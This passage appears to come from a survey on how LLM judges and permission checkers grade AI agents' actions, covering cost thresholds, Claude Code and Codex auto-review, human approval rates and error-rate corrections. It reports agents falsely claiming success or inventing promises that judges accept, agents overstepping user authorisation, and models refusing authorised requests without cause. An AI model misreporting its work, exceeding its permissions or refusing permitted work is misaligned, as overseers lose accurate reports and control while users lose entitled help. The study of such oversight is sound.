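One explanation is that judges trust the agent's account of what it did. The effect of confident closing messages supports this, as do Mohammadi's invented promises. The step-checking judge missed 41 of these promises, and in 11 of those cases it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

OSReward also offers some support. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions from the record lowered judges' accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the number of screenshots affected accuracy much less and changed only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely mainly on the agent's narrative. But the comparison is uneven, since these tests removed all the text and always left at least one screenshot. Much of the text also records actions, not the agent's opinion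 of them. Removing only the stated reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, when it should have raised accuracy if that reasoning mostly misled judges.

Hiding the agent's claims did not solve the problem either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested judges with the agent's closing message removed, and with all of the agent's text removed. No version exceeded the AUROC of 0.65 mentioned earlier. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate personal apps, the judges saw only a list of calls, and their best AUROC was 0.54. They now tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of calls as evidence of success.

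Fluency is a separate explanation, because a pleasant conversation can earn a good grade even when the agent claims nothing false. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service conversations. Of the conversations they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample. One agent's conversations broke off mid-task, yet one of them got the highest rating of any deliberately weakened version, 4.6 out of 7. The raters were asked how the conversation felt, so these ratings were not careless. A judge given a vague instruction to rate quality may also be rating how the conversation felt.

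Model judges in the same study did better when given a different question and more information. Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.49 when it rated the conversation from a customer's point of view, without seeing the task or the tool calls. Its AUROC rose to 0.73 when it saw both and rated whether the agent followed policy and solved the problem. This version was strict. It accepted 1,460 of about 3,700 conversations, of which 292 had failed. Given the overall failure rate of 40.2%, it accepted about 20% of the failures and rejected about 47% of the successes. Because the question and the information changed together, the study can't show which mattered more.

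Missing information causes some false accepts, since no judge can detect a skipped check in steps it never sees. But it doesn't explain why the full transcript and the policy made so little difference to GPT-4.1 mini. Missing information can also cause false rejections. Im used the same model to approve writes before the agent made them, and gave it only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status began at character 950, so it was cut off. The model rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was still pending. As a judge, this model passed nearly everything, so its instructions seem to determine whether it rejects an action when evidence is missing.

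Judges sometimes failed to use evidence that was available to them. A simple classifier that counts short sequences of calls reached an AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld. It had an advantage over the judges because it could learn from labelled runs which patterns go with false claims, such as reading data without changing anything. But even when *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* told judges explicitly that reading alone can't complete a task that requires changes, they still did little better than chance.

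Finally, bad actions may really be scarce, in which case it makes sense for a judge to require strong evidence before rejecting one. Let π be the share of actions that the judge expects to be bad, and let *L* be how many times more likely the evidence is if the action is bad than if it is good. If both errors cost the same, the judge should reject the action only when

*L* > (1 − π)/π

In Im's runs without safeguards, this threshold differs widely between airline and retail tasks. The write check flagged a forbidden write in 58 of 300 airline runs and 2 of 240 retail runs. At these rates, a judge should require evidence favoring a forbidden write by about 4 to 1 before rejecting an airline run for one, and by 119 to 1 before rejecting a retail run.

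The scarcity of bad cases can't directly explain a high false-accept rate, because that rate counts only bad cases. Bad cases were also common in these tests, making up 57% of the runs in OSReward. Judges could still be lenient because they assign failure a low prior probability. In one experiment, a judge passed more answers after being shown mostly acceptances, which fits this explanation. A direct test would vary the share of bad actions while keeping their difficulty the same. The difficult runs in OSReward don't provide this test, because they contain both more failures and harder ones. The formula also assumes that the two errors are equally harmful, which is false when a command could delete a customer's data.

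## How grading changes with the harm an action could do

A grader that treats wrongly allowing an action and wrongly stopping one as equally bad should stop any action that is more likely to be unacceptable than acceptable. But the two errors rarely do equal harm. If a coding agent wrongly deletes a shared database, a company can lose weeks of work, while a needless stop may delay a developer by a few seconds.

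Let *p* be the chance that the action is unacceptable, given everything the grader knows. Let *H* be the cost of passing an unacceptable action and *C* the cost of stopping an acceptable one. Passing the action has an expected cost of *pH*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The grader should therefore stop the action when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

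| Cost of passing a bad action, compared with stopping a good one | Stop the action when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% |

When *H* is 99 times *C*, the grader should stop even an action that is 98% likely to be fine. Most of the actions it stops near this threshold will be acceptable, so a high false-reject rate on dangerous actions doesn't by itself show poor judgement.

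The harm done by a bad action (*H*), relative to that of a needless stop (*C*), also changes how much evidence a grader needs. If the grader expects a share π of actions to be bad, the evidence must favour a bad action by more than (*C*/*H*) × (1 − π)/π to 1. In Im's retail runs, where forbidden writes were rare, this threshold was 119 to 1 when the two harms were set equal. If a forbidden write does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the threshold falls to 1.2 to 1.

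### Reversibility, reach and authorisation

*H* depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action and how many people it affects. A bad edit to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version, takes one command to reverse. Deleting the only copy of a file is permanent, and it is worse if a whole team uses that file.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) turns these properties into a seven-level scale for agents that handle email, calendars and files. The bottom two levels are for runs with no harmful effect and for blocked attempts. A harmful action that affects only the user gets level 2 if it is reversible and level 3 if it isn't. Level 4 is for actions that reach another person or shared data, level 5 is for actions that give somebody new access, and level 6 is for a chain of harmful actions that get progressively worse.

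The levels are a ranking, so they can't replace *H* in the formula. For example, sending a colleague an unwanted calendar invitation would be level 4, while deleting the only copy of the user's thesis would be level 3.

Models are fairly good at rating severity on this scale. Three models graded 188 runs, and each gave the same level as a fixed program 86% to 97% of the time. Two tended to rate the harm too high. All three missed the escalating chains and placed them at level 4.

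Authorisation mainly affects *p*. Suppose a user writes "delete the old test database". The request doesn't make the deletion any less permanent, but it makes it almost certain that the user wants it. A grader that looked only for damage would miss many unauthorised actions, because an agent can exceed its permission without damaging anything. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, at similar rates whether or not the action did direct harm.

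A single pass mark can't suit every action. Suppose an edit to a file under version control and an email to every customer each have a 5% chance of being unacceptable. If a bad edit does no more harm than a needless stop, the grader should pass the edit. If a bad email does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the grader should stop the email. A single pass mark would treat both the same way, because they are equally likely to be acceptable.

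In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) compared uniform and graded cut-offs for the permissions an agent receives before it starts a task. A small trained model estimates how likely the task is to need each of 15 permissions, and the system grants those that score above a cut-off. The graded version requires a score of 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the least risky. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the 0.8 cut-off would be right when wrongly granting a permission does four times as much harm as wrongly withholding it.

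| Cut-offs | Remaining risk | Tasks that got every permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 78% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 by risk | 0.53 | 79% |
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 73% |

Remaining risk is the average weight of the unnecessary permissions granted per task, with the riskiest counting three times as much as the least risky. The graded cut-offs left less risk than a uniform cut-off of 0.5 and withheld needed permissions about as often. A uniform cut-off of 0.8 reduced the risk further but left more tasks without a permission they needed. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, switching from the uniform 0.5 to the graded cut-offs lowered remaining risk from 1.12 to 0.91, but it also lowered the share of tasks that received every permission they needed from 89% to 86%. The test had only 100 tasks, so each percentage point is one task.

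### How permission checkers grade a command

A coding agent can write any shell command, so nobody can list the acceptable ones. Anthropic's agent Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex can stop and ask the user before taking certain actions. Both companies now offer a model that answers in the user's place.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how its checker works. Two groups of actions skip the checker because they can do little lasting damage. One is reading and searching files, which changes nothing. The other is editing files inside the project, where version control can usually undo a mistake. A classifier grades everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, by working through these questions:

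1. **What would the action really do?** If a command runs a script that the agent wrote earlier, the classifier judges the contents of the script. It treats several commands joined together as one action.
2. **Does that effect break a rule?** More than 20 default rules cover permanent destruction, sending internal data outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. A few exceptions allow routine steps such as installing packages that the project already lists.
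3. **Do the user's words cover it?** Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them. The classifier would block this because the deletion can't be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

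The rules differ in whether a user can override them. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a user can override a "soft" rule by specifically describing the action. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. This fits the cost formula, since a specific request lowers *p* far more than a vague one. A "hard" rule applies even if the user asks for the action. This makes sense when the user isn't entitled to permit the action, as when an employer forbids sending its code to outside services.

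Anthropic measured the classifier's false rejects on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and false accepts on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The first of the classifier's two stages gives a quick yes or no and leans towards stopping the action. The second reasons about whatever the first has flagged.

| | Benign actions stopped | Overeager actions passed |
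|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless stops but lets through more overeager actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on *H*. Suppose one in every 1,000 graded actions is dangerous. For every 1,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 81 needless stops and adds about 0.1 misses, so it is worth using only if a miss does less harm than about 780 needless stops. That is probably true of most commands, but for one that could erase a customer database, the first stage alone would probably be the better grader. The calculation is rough because the 17% is based on only about nine misses.

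*C* also depends on what happens after a stop. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the stop and usually finds another way, so a needless stop adds one retry. If every stop ended the session, *C* would be much higher and the classifier would have to be more lenient.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

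### OpenAI's reviewer

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can't reach the network or change files elsewhere. When a command needs access outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions automatically, but high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

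The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Some of those users may have approved actions they should have refused, so the remaining 0.9% may not all be false rejections. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of a different set of actions, taken from real sessions, so the higher rate doesn't establish that the reviewer is better.

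The two checkers also see different information. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says its reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, the tool calls and their results. It can also look things up but rarely does. Anthropic's classifier sees only the user's messages and the tool calls, because adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. With the tool calls alone, it missed even fewer overeager actions but stopped things users had plainly asked for.

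### When the user leaves the limits unstated

Users often don't say how far their permission extends. In one task from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and an LLM-based permission checker approves. When the request says the agent may delete only the user's own files, the checker stops the same command.

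Yang and colleagues ran three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 tasks of this kind. The answer key defined which objects the agent could change. The three checkers allowed 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions respectively. They didn't stop these actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

Most of the failures had a common cause. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. Yang and colleagues therefore added one statement of the limits to each request and had the checkers grade the same actions again:

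| Checker | Out-of-scope actions passed, before → after | Authorised actions stopped, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" rates come from repeating the original test, so they differ slightly from the first run. Both error rates fell, so the checkers got better at telling the two kinds of action apart and didn't just become stricter. Using a stronger model did not have this effect. Codex's checker passed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's passed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a stop.

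Some commands can't be graded without earlier tool results. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier tool result. In a separate test with a common procedure and several models, checkers that were given the limits passed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. This is a drawback of withholding tool results, as Anthropic's classifier does.

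The added statements were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, but a real user's instructions might not be. The original miss rates also partly reflect missing instructions. Still, a checker can act sensibly without knowing the exact limits. If the request doesn't make clear whose files the agent may delete, *p* is well above 1%, which is enough reason to stop and ask before a permanent deletion.

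*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of authorisation with 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request and target, but the action is authorised in only one. A model passes a pair only if it acts when authorised and refuses when not, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The models were deciding whether to act themselves rather than grading another agent's action, but both tasks require the same judgement about permission.

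Without any information about authorisation, the two versions in each pair look identical, and ten models passed 5.8% of the pairs on average. They passed 49% when they received a list of what the user may do and a label on each document stating who wrote it and whether the system had verified that person. The share of unauthorised requests they carried out fell from 60% to 14%.

In every condition, the models failed to carry out 37% to 39% of the authorised requests. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning permission. In another 12%, it claimed that an authorisation was missing when nothing in its input indicated this. A model that refuses an authorised request because the data is sensitive is treating the size of the possible harm as if it were the chance that the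 action is wrong.

### How often people stop a bad command

The checkers replace a human reviewer, who sets a weak standard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do object when considering a whole approach.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. It also doesn't show that they trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

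Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier stopped a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases the reverse happened. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

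Anthropic makes the classifier and ran the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful. The trial compared the two only on dangerous commands, so it can't show which better distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model rated each session's actions from 0 to 10 for harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm (rated 7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

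People make better approval decisions when they can see what they are approving. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from to judge the request.

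| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

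These error rates affect when a checker should ask the user instead of deciding for itself. Let *K* be the loss from interrupting the user, and let *r* be the share of bad actions that the user stops. If the user approves every good action, asking has an expected loss of *K* + (1 − *r*)*pH*. Suppose *H* is 99 times *C* and *K* is a tenth of *C*. If the user stops every bad action, asking is best for any *p* between 0.1% and 90%. If the user stops 13.6% of them, as the testers did, asking is best only when *p* is between about 0.7% and 1.0%. Above that range, the checker should stop the action itself, because asking an inattentive user is nearly the same as approving.

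### Whether graders are stricter where the harm is greater

The cost formula gives a standard for how strict graders should be. The evidence that they follow it is mixed.

The most direct evidence comes from Codex's reviewer, which rates both how risky an action is and how well the user has authorised it. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with stated limits, it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It stopped all 46 that it rated high-risk, but only 14 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of the 16 it approved, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small.

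This reviewer is stricter about actions it considers more dangerous, but it takes that principle too far. The less harm an action could do, the more likely it must be to be unauthorised before the reviewer should stop it, but low harm doesn't make an unauthorised action acceptable. Under the formula, an action that is 95% likely to be unauthorised should pass only if the harm it could do is less than a nineteenth of the harm of a needless stop.

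People show a similar pattern, although only roughly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. These are the approval rates among the 34 participants who decided on every action:

| Action the user hadn't asked for | Approved |
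|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Participants treated the phone call very differently from the rest. But they approved the permanent deletion as often as the cheap insurance, so reversibility made no visible difference. The public post had the lowest approval rate, which fits its wider reach, but the difference is only five people and could easily be chance. In another group, a model decided which actions needed human approval. It sent all seven of these actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

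In a public browser game, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions and found these miss rates:

| Type of threat | Approved by players |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's settings | 23.8% |
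| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players seem to have reacted more to how dangerous a command looked than to what it would do. They caught the most conspicuous commands most often, but these aren't necessarily the most harmful, since stolen credentials can do more damage than a deleted folder. They also denied 45% of the commands that deleted a project's build output, which the agent can recreate in moments. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than in ordinary work, so the differences between categories are more informative than the rates.

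*ManagerBench* (2025) found that models choosing their own actions avoid harm more often in scenarios that people consider more harmful. That doesn't show that the same models would be stricter when grading another agent's action. When grading in Im's study of τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 mini passed nearly all the forbidden writes, even though it could see the tool calls.

None of these comparisons varies harm alone. A more harmful command may also be easier to recognise or more clearly outside the user's request. A cleaner test would use four versions of the same deletion, with and without the user's permission, in a temporary folder and in a customer database. A grader that adjusts its threshold to the harm should stop more deletions from the database whether or not the user permitted them, including some permitted in vague terms. If the grader only recognises unauthorised deletions more easily in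 the database, it should stop more of those there but no more of the authorised ones.

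## Measuring a grader's errors and correcting for them

To estimate a grader's false-accept and false-reject rates, people label a sample of actions and compare their labels with the grader's verdicts. The estimates can be badly wrong if the sample contains too few bad actions or comes from a different source than the actions the grader will be used on.

### What accuracy and consistency hide

Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are bad. A grader that accepts everything is right 98% of the time, but it catches none of the bad actions, so its false-accept rate is 100%. A grader that catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 30 good actions is right only 96.5% of the time.

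*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a detector that judges whether an agent verified its own work. Of the 81 human labels, 75 were negative, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with 93% of them. The paper's detector had a kappa of only 0.29.

Self-consistency is no better as a test, because a grader that accepts everything also gives the same verdict every time. The judge in Im's study nearly always repeated its verdicts but still passed most of the failed runs. A majority vote over several answers from one judge helps only if its mistakes vary from one answer to the next. Mohammadi tried this with three answers from the step-checking judge at the simulated refund desk, which tripled the number of judge calls without a measurable gain. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three answers had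 flagged the run.

### Checking what the grader accepted

A common way to check a grader is to read some of the actions it flagged and count how many are actually bad. This shows how far to trust a flag, but it can't reveal false accepts, which are all among the actions the grader didn't flag.

In an economics example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so a check of the flagged postings would have found very few mistakes. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The misses were systematic, since the model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. A bad action in a long agent run may be similarly easy to miss.

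*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents and used a text-matching rule to search their messages for warnings about injected instructions. The author first reviewed only the messages the rule had flagged, then read some of the others and found that the rule had caught only 16 of 27 warnings. The rule may have missed more, because nobody read the messages from 18 of the 45 runs.

The sample should therefore include accepted and flagged actions, drawn separately for each type of action and level of risk. If only 100 of 10,000 actions are irreversible, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them, which is too few to show anything about the actions that matter most. Drawing from each group separately fixes this, but the groups then have the wrong proportions, so each result has to count in proportion to the size of its group. Here is an invented example:

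| Group | Actions | Checked by people | Bad among those checked | Estimated bad in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, flagged | 200 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Reads, accepted | 8,800 | 100 | 1 | 88 |
| Writes, flagged | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Writes, accepted | 900 | 150 | 10 | 60 |

The estimated false-accept rate is 88/168 (52%) for reads and 60/140 (43%) for writes. Ignoring the group sizes would give 1/21 (5%) for reads and 10/50 (20%) for writes.

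The estimate for reads is fragile because each accepted read that people check stands for 88 others. If the checkers had found two bad reads instead of one, the false-accept rate would be 69%, and if they had found none, it would be zero. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of software that detects security threats, had groups ranging from 73 to 5,861 items. It gives a separate interval for each group because a single interval for the total would suggest more precision than the sample supports. When the budget is limited, most of the checking should go to large groups of accepted actions and to groups where a miss would do the most harm.

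The people who label the sample shouldn't see the grader's verdicts or choose the cases. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the reviewer picked runs partly because a detector had flagged them, so the agreement figures apply only to those runs, not to the whole collection.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can use them to correct its overall count of bad actions. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges.

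Let *θ* be the true share of bad actions. Let *c* be the catch rate, which is 1 minus the false-accept rate, and let *f* be the false-flag rate, which is the same as the false-reject rate. The share of actions that the grader flags, *p*, consists of bad actions it catches and good actions it wrongly flags:

*p* = *cθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose a judge catches 20% of bad actions, wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and flags 5% of all actions. The true rate of bad actions is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.20 − 0.02), or about 17%. Out of 10,000 actions, about 1,667 are bad, and the judge catches 333 of them. It also flags 167 of the 8,333 good ones, for a total of 500 flags. Treating the 5% flag rate as the rate of bad actions would therefore understate the true rate by a factor of more than three.

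The correction estimates how many bad actions there are but doesn't identify them. In this example, 1,333 bad actions remain among the 9,500 that the judge accepted.

### When the formula breaks

The formula divides by *c* − *f*, so the estimate becomes unstable when the two rates are close together. In the example, *c* − *f* is 0.18, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the estimate by 5.6 points. If the judge caught 4% of bad actions instead of 20%, the same error would change it by 50 points. When the two rates are equal, the judge flags good and bad actions equally often, so its flags can't be used to estimate how many are bad.

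The formula can also give a negative bad rate, which is impossible, when the judge flags fewer actions than the false-flag rate alone would produce. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to four sets of film recommendations. One of the two error rates rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Rounding a negative estimate up to zero doesn't make it informative. In *Catching One in Five*, for example, the automated check passed all 100 conversations with a coffee-ordering agent, so the corrected rate would be at most zero, yet people confirmed 23 defects.

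A less visible problem arises when the error rates in the labelled sample differ from those in real use. A change in the share of bad actions alone is harmless, because the formula doesn't assume any particular share. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in an experiment where the average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points as the share changed. But a change in the kinds of action can alter the catch rate. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad writes and 20% of bad reads. If the bad actions in the labelled sample are half writes and half reads, the judge catches 50% of them. If 90% of the bad actions in real use are reads, it catches only 26%. Correcting each type of action separately avoids this error.

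Comparisons between agents are especially risky. Suppose 10% of agent A's actions and 12% of agent B's are bad, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of each agent's good actions. Suppose it also catches 60% of A's bad actions but only 40% of B's, perhaps because B explains its actions more persuasively. The judge then flags 10.5% of A's actions and 9.2% of B's. If a developer measures the judge's error rates on A and uses them to correct both results, the corrected bad rates are 10% for A and 7.6% for B, so B appears better even though it is worse.

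Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. With one judge, *c* − *f* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring *c* − *f* for each model before reusing any error rates. That requires labels for both models, so reuse saves much less labeling.

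Labelling more answers narrows the uncertainty but doesn't make the sample more representative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about an audit of 288 answers, which may not have resembled the 300 answers the correction was meant for.

If people can label a random sample of the agent's actual actions, prediction-powered inference offers an alternative that doesn't divide by *c* − *f*. It starts with the bad rate people found in the sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the sample and the full set. Suppose people find that 15% of the sampled actions are bad, and the judge flags 4% of the sample but 5% of the full set. The simplest version adds the one-point difference and estimates 16%. Another version, PPI++, gives the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals contained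 the true value about as often as they should, even when the judge was weak.

### Setting bounds on the error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction treats the estimated error rates as if they were exact. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which needs only a range for each rate. It still uses a small set of actions that people have labelled and a much larger set that only the judge has graded.

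The method looks for the values of *θ*, *c* and *f* that make the observed counts most likely. Each labelled action falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

- bad and flagged: *θc*
- bad and accepted: *θ*(1 − *c*)
- good and flagged: (1 − *θ*)*f*
- good and accepted: (1 − *θ*)(1 − *f*)

For the unlabelled actions, only the judge's verdict is known, and the probability of a flag is *cθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*), as before. The method searches for the best combination of *c*, *f* and *θ* but keeps *c* and *f* within their ranges, so that a few odd labels can't push them towards implausible values.

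Shen and colleagues calculate the ranges from the labelled set, as the central 75% of the plausible values for each rate, though the ranges could also come from earlier experience with the judge. If the judge caught 4 of 20 bad actions, they require the catch rate to lie between about 13% and 33%. The ranges narrow as people label more actions.

On a set of toxic comments and a set of possibly unsafe replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best alternatives. A version that treats cases separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. Nobody has reported a similar test on agents' actions, where errors may depend more heavily on the type of action.

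If a range excludes the true rate, the estimate is biased, and grading more actions with the judge won't remove the bias. The range for the false-flag rate matters most when bad actions are rare. If 5% of actions are bad, a small error in the false-flag rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the catch rate, because there are 19 good actions for every bad one.

### How little a small sample shows

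Anthropic's permission checker passed about 9 of 52 overeager actions, or 17%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, shows how uncertain this figure is. For an observed share *s* of *n* cases, its two ends are

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 9 misses in 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The checker may miss one overeager action in eleven or almost one in three.

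Narrowing this interval to about five percentage points either side would require around 220 bad actions. If one action in 50 is bad, people would have to label about 11,000 randomly chosen actions to find that many. This is another reason to sample more heavily where bad actions are likely.

A grader that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its false-flag rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs had faults, only 55% of its flags would be correct at that rate, compared with all of them at a rate of zero.

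These uncertainties carry over into the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose the judge in the earlier example got its error rates from a sample in which it caught 10 of 50 bad actions and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 good ones. The interval for the catch rate is 11% to 33%, and that uncertainty alone puts the true bad rate anywhere between 10% and 33%. The interval for the false-flag rate is 0.8% to 5.0%, and at the upper end the judge's flags could all be false alarms. The estimate of 17% should therefore always be reported with an interval.

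One way to calculate that interval is to repeat the correction many times with randomly varied inputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when estimating how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it drew a new sample of papers and new values for the two error rates, then recorded the corrected result. The middle 95% of these results forms the interval. Drawing whole papers instead of individual comments matters because comments on the same paper resemble each other. For agents, the equivalent is drawing whole runs instead of single actions.

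### Tests with known answers

Developers can get more bad actions by damaging a good run instead of waiting for an agent to make mistakes. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses this method to test judges without human labels. The judge has to choose the better of the original and damaged versions. It compares every pair twice, in opposite orders, because some judges favour whichever version comes first.

KC tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge of written answers in four languages. The model compared original answers with copies damaged by changes such as removing sentences, altering numbers and repeating passages. It chose the original 83.5% of the time in Hindi but only 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict for just 48% of the pairs when their order was swapped. These figures are rough because there were only ten original answers per language.

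*BabelJudge* also defines nine ways to damage an agent's run, such as changing an argument, swapping one tool for another, inventing a tool call, removing a step or cutting the run in half. Another adds redundant steps to test whether the judge prefers longer runs. KC has published no results for agent runs.

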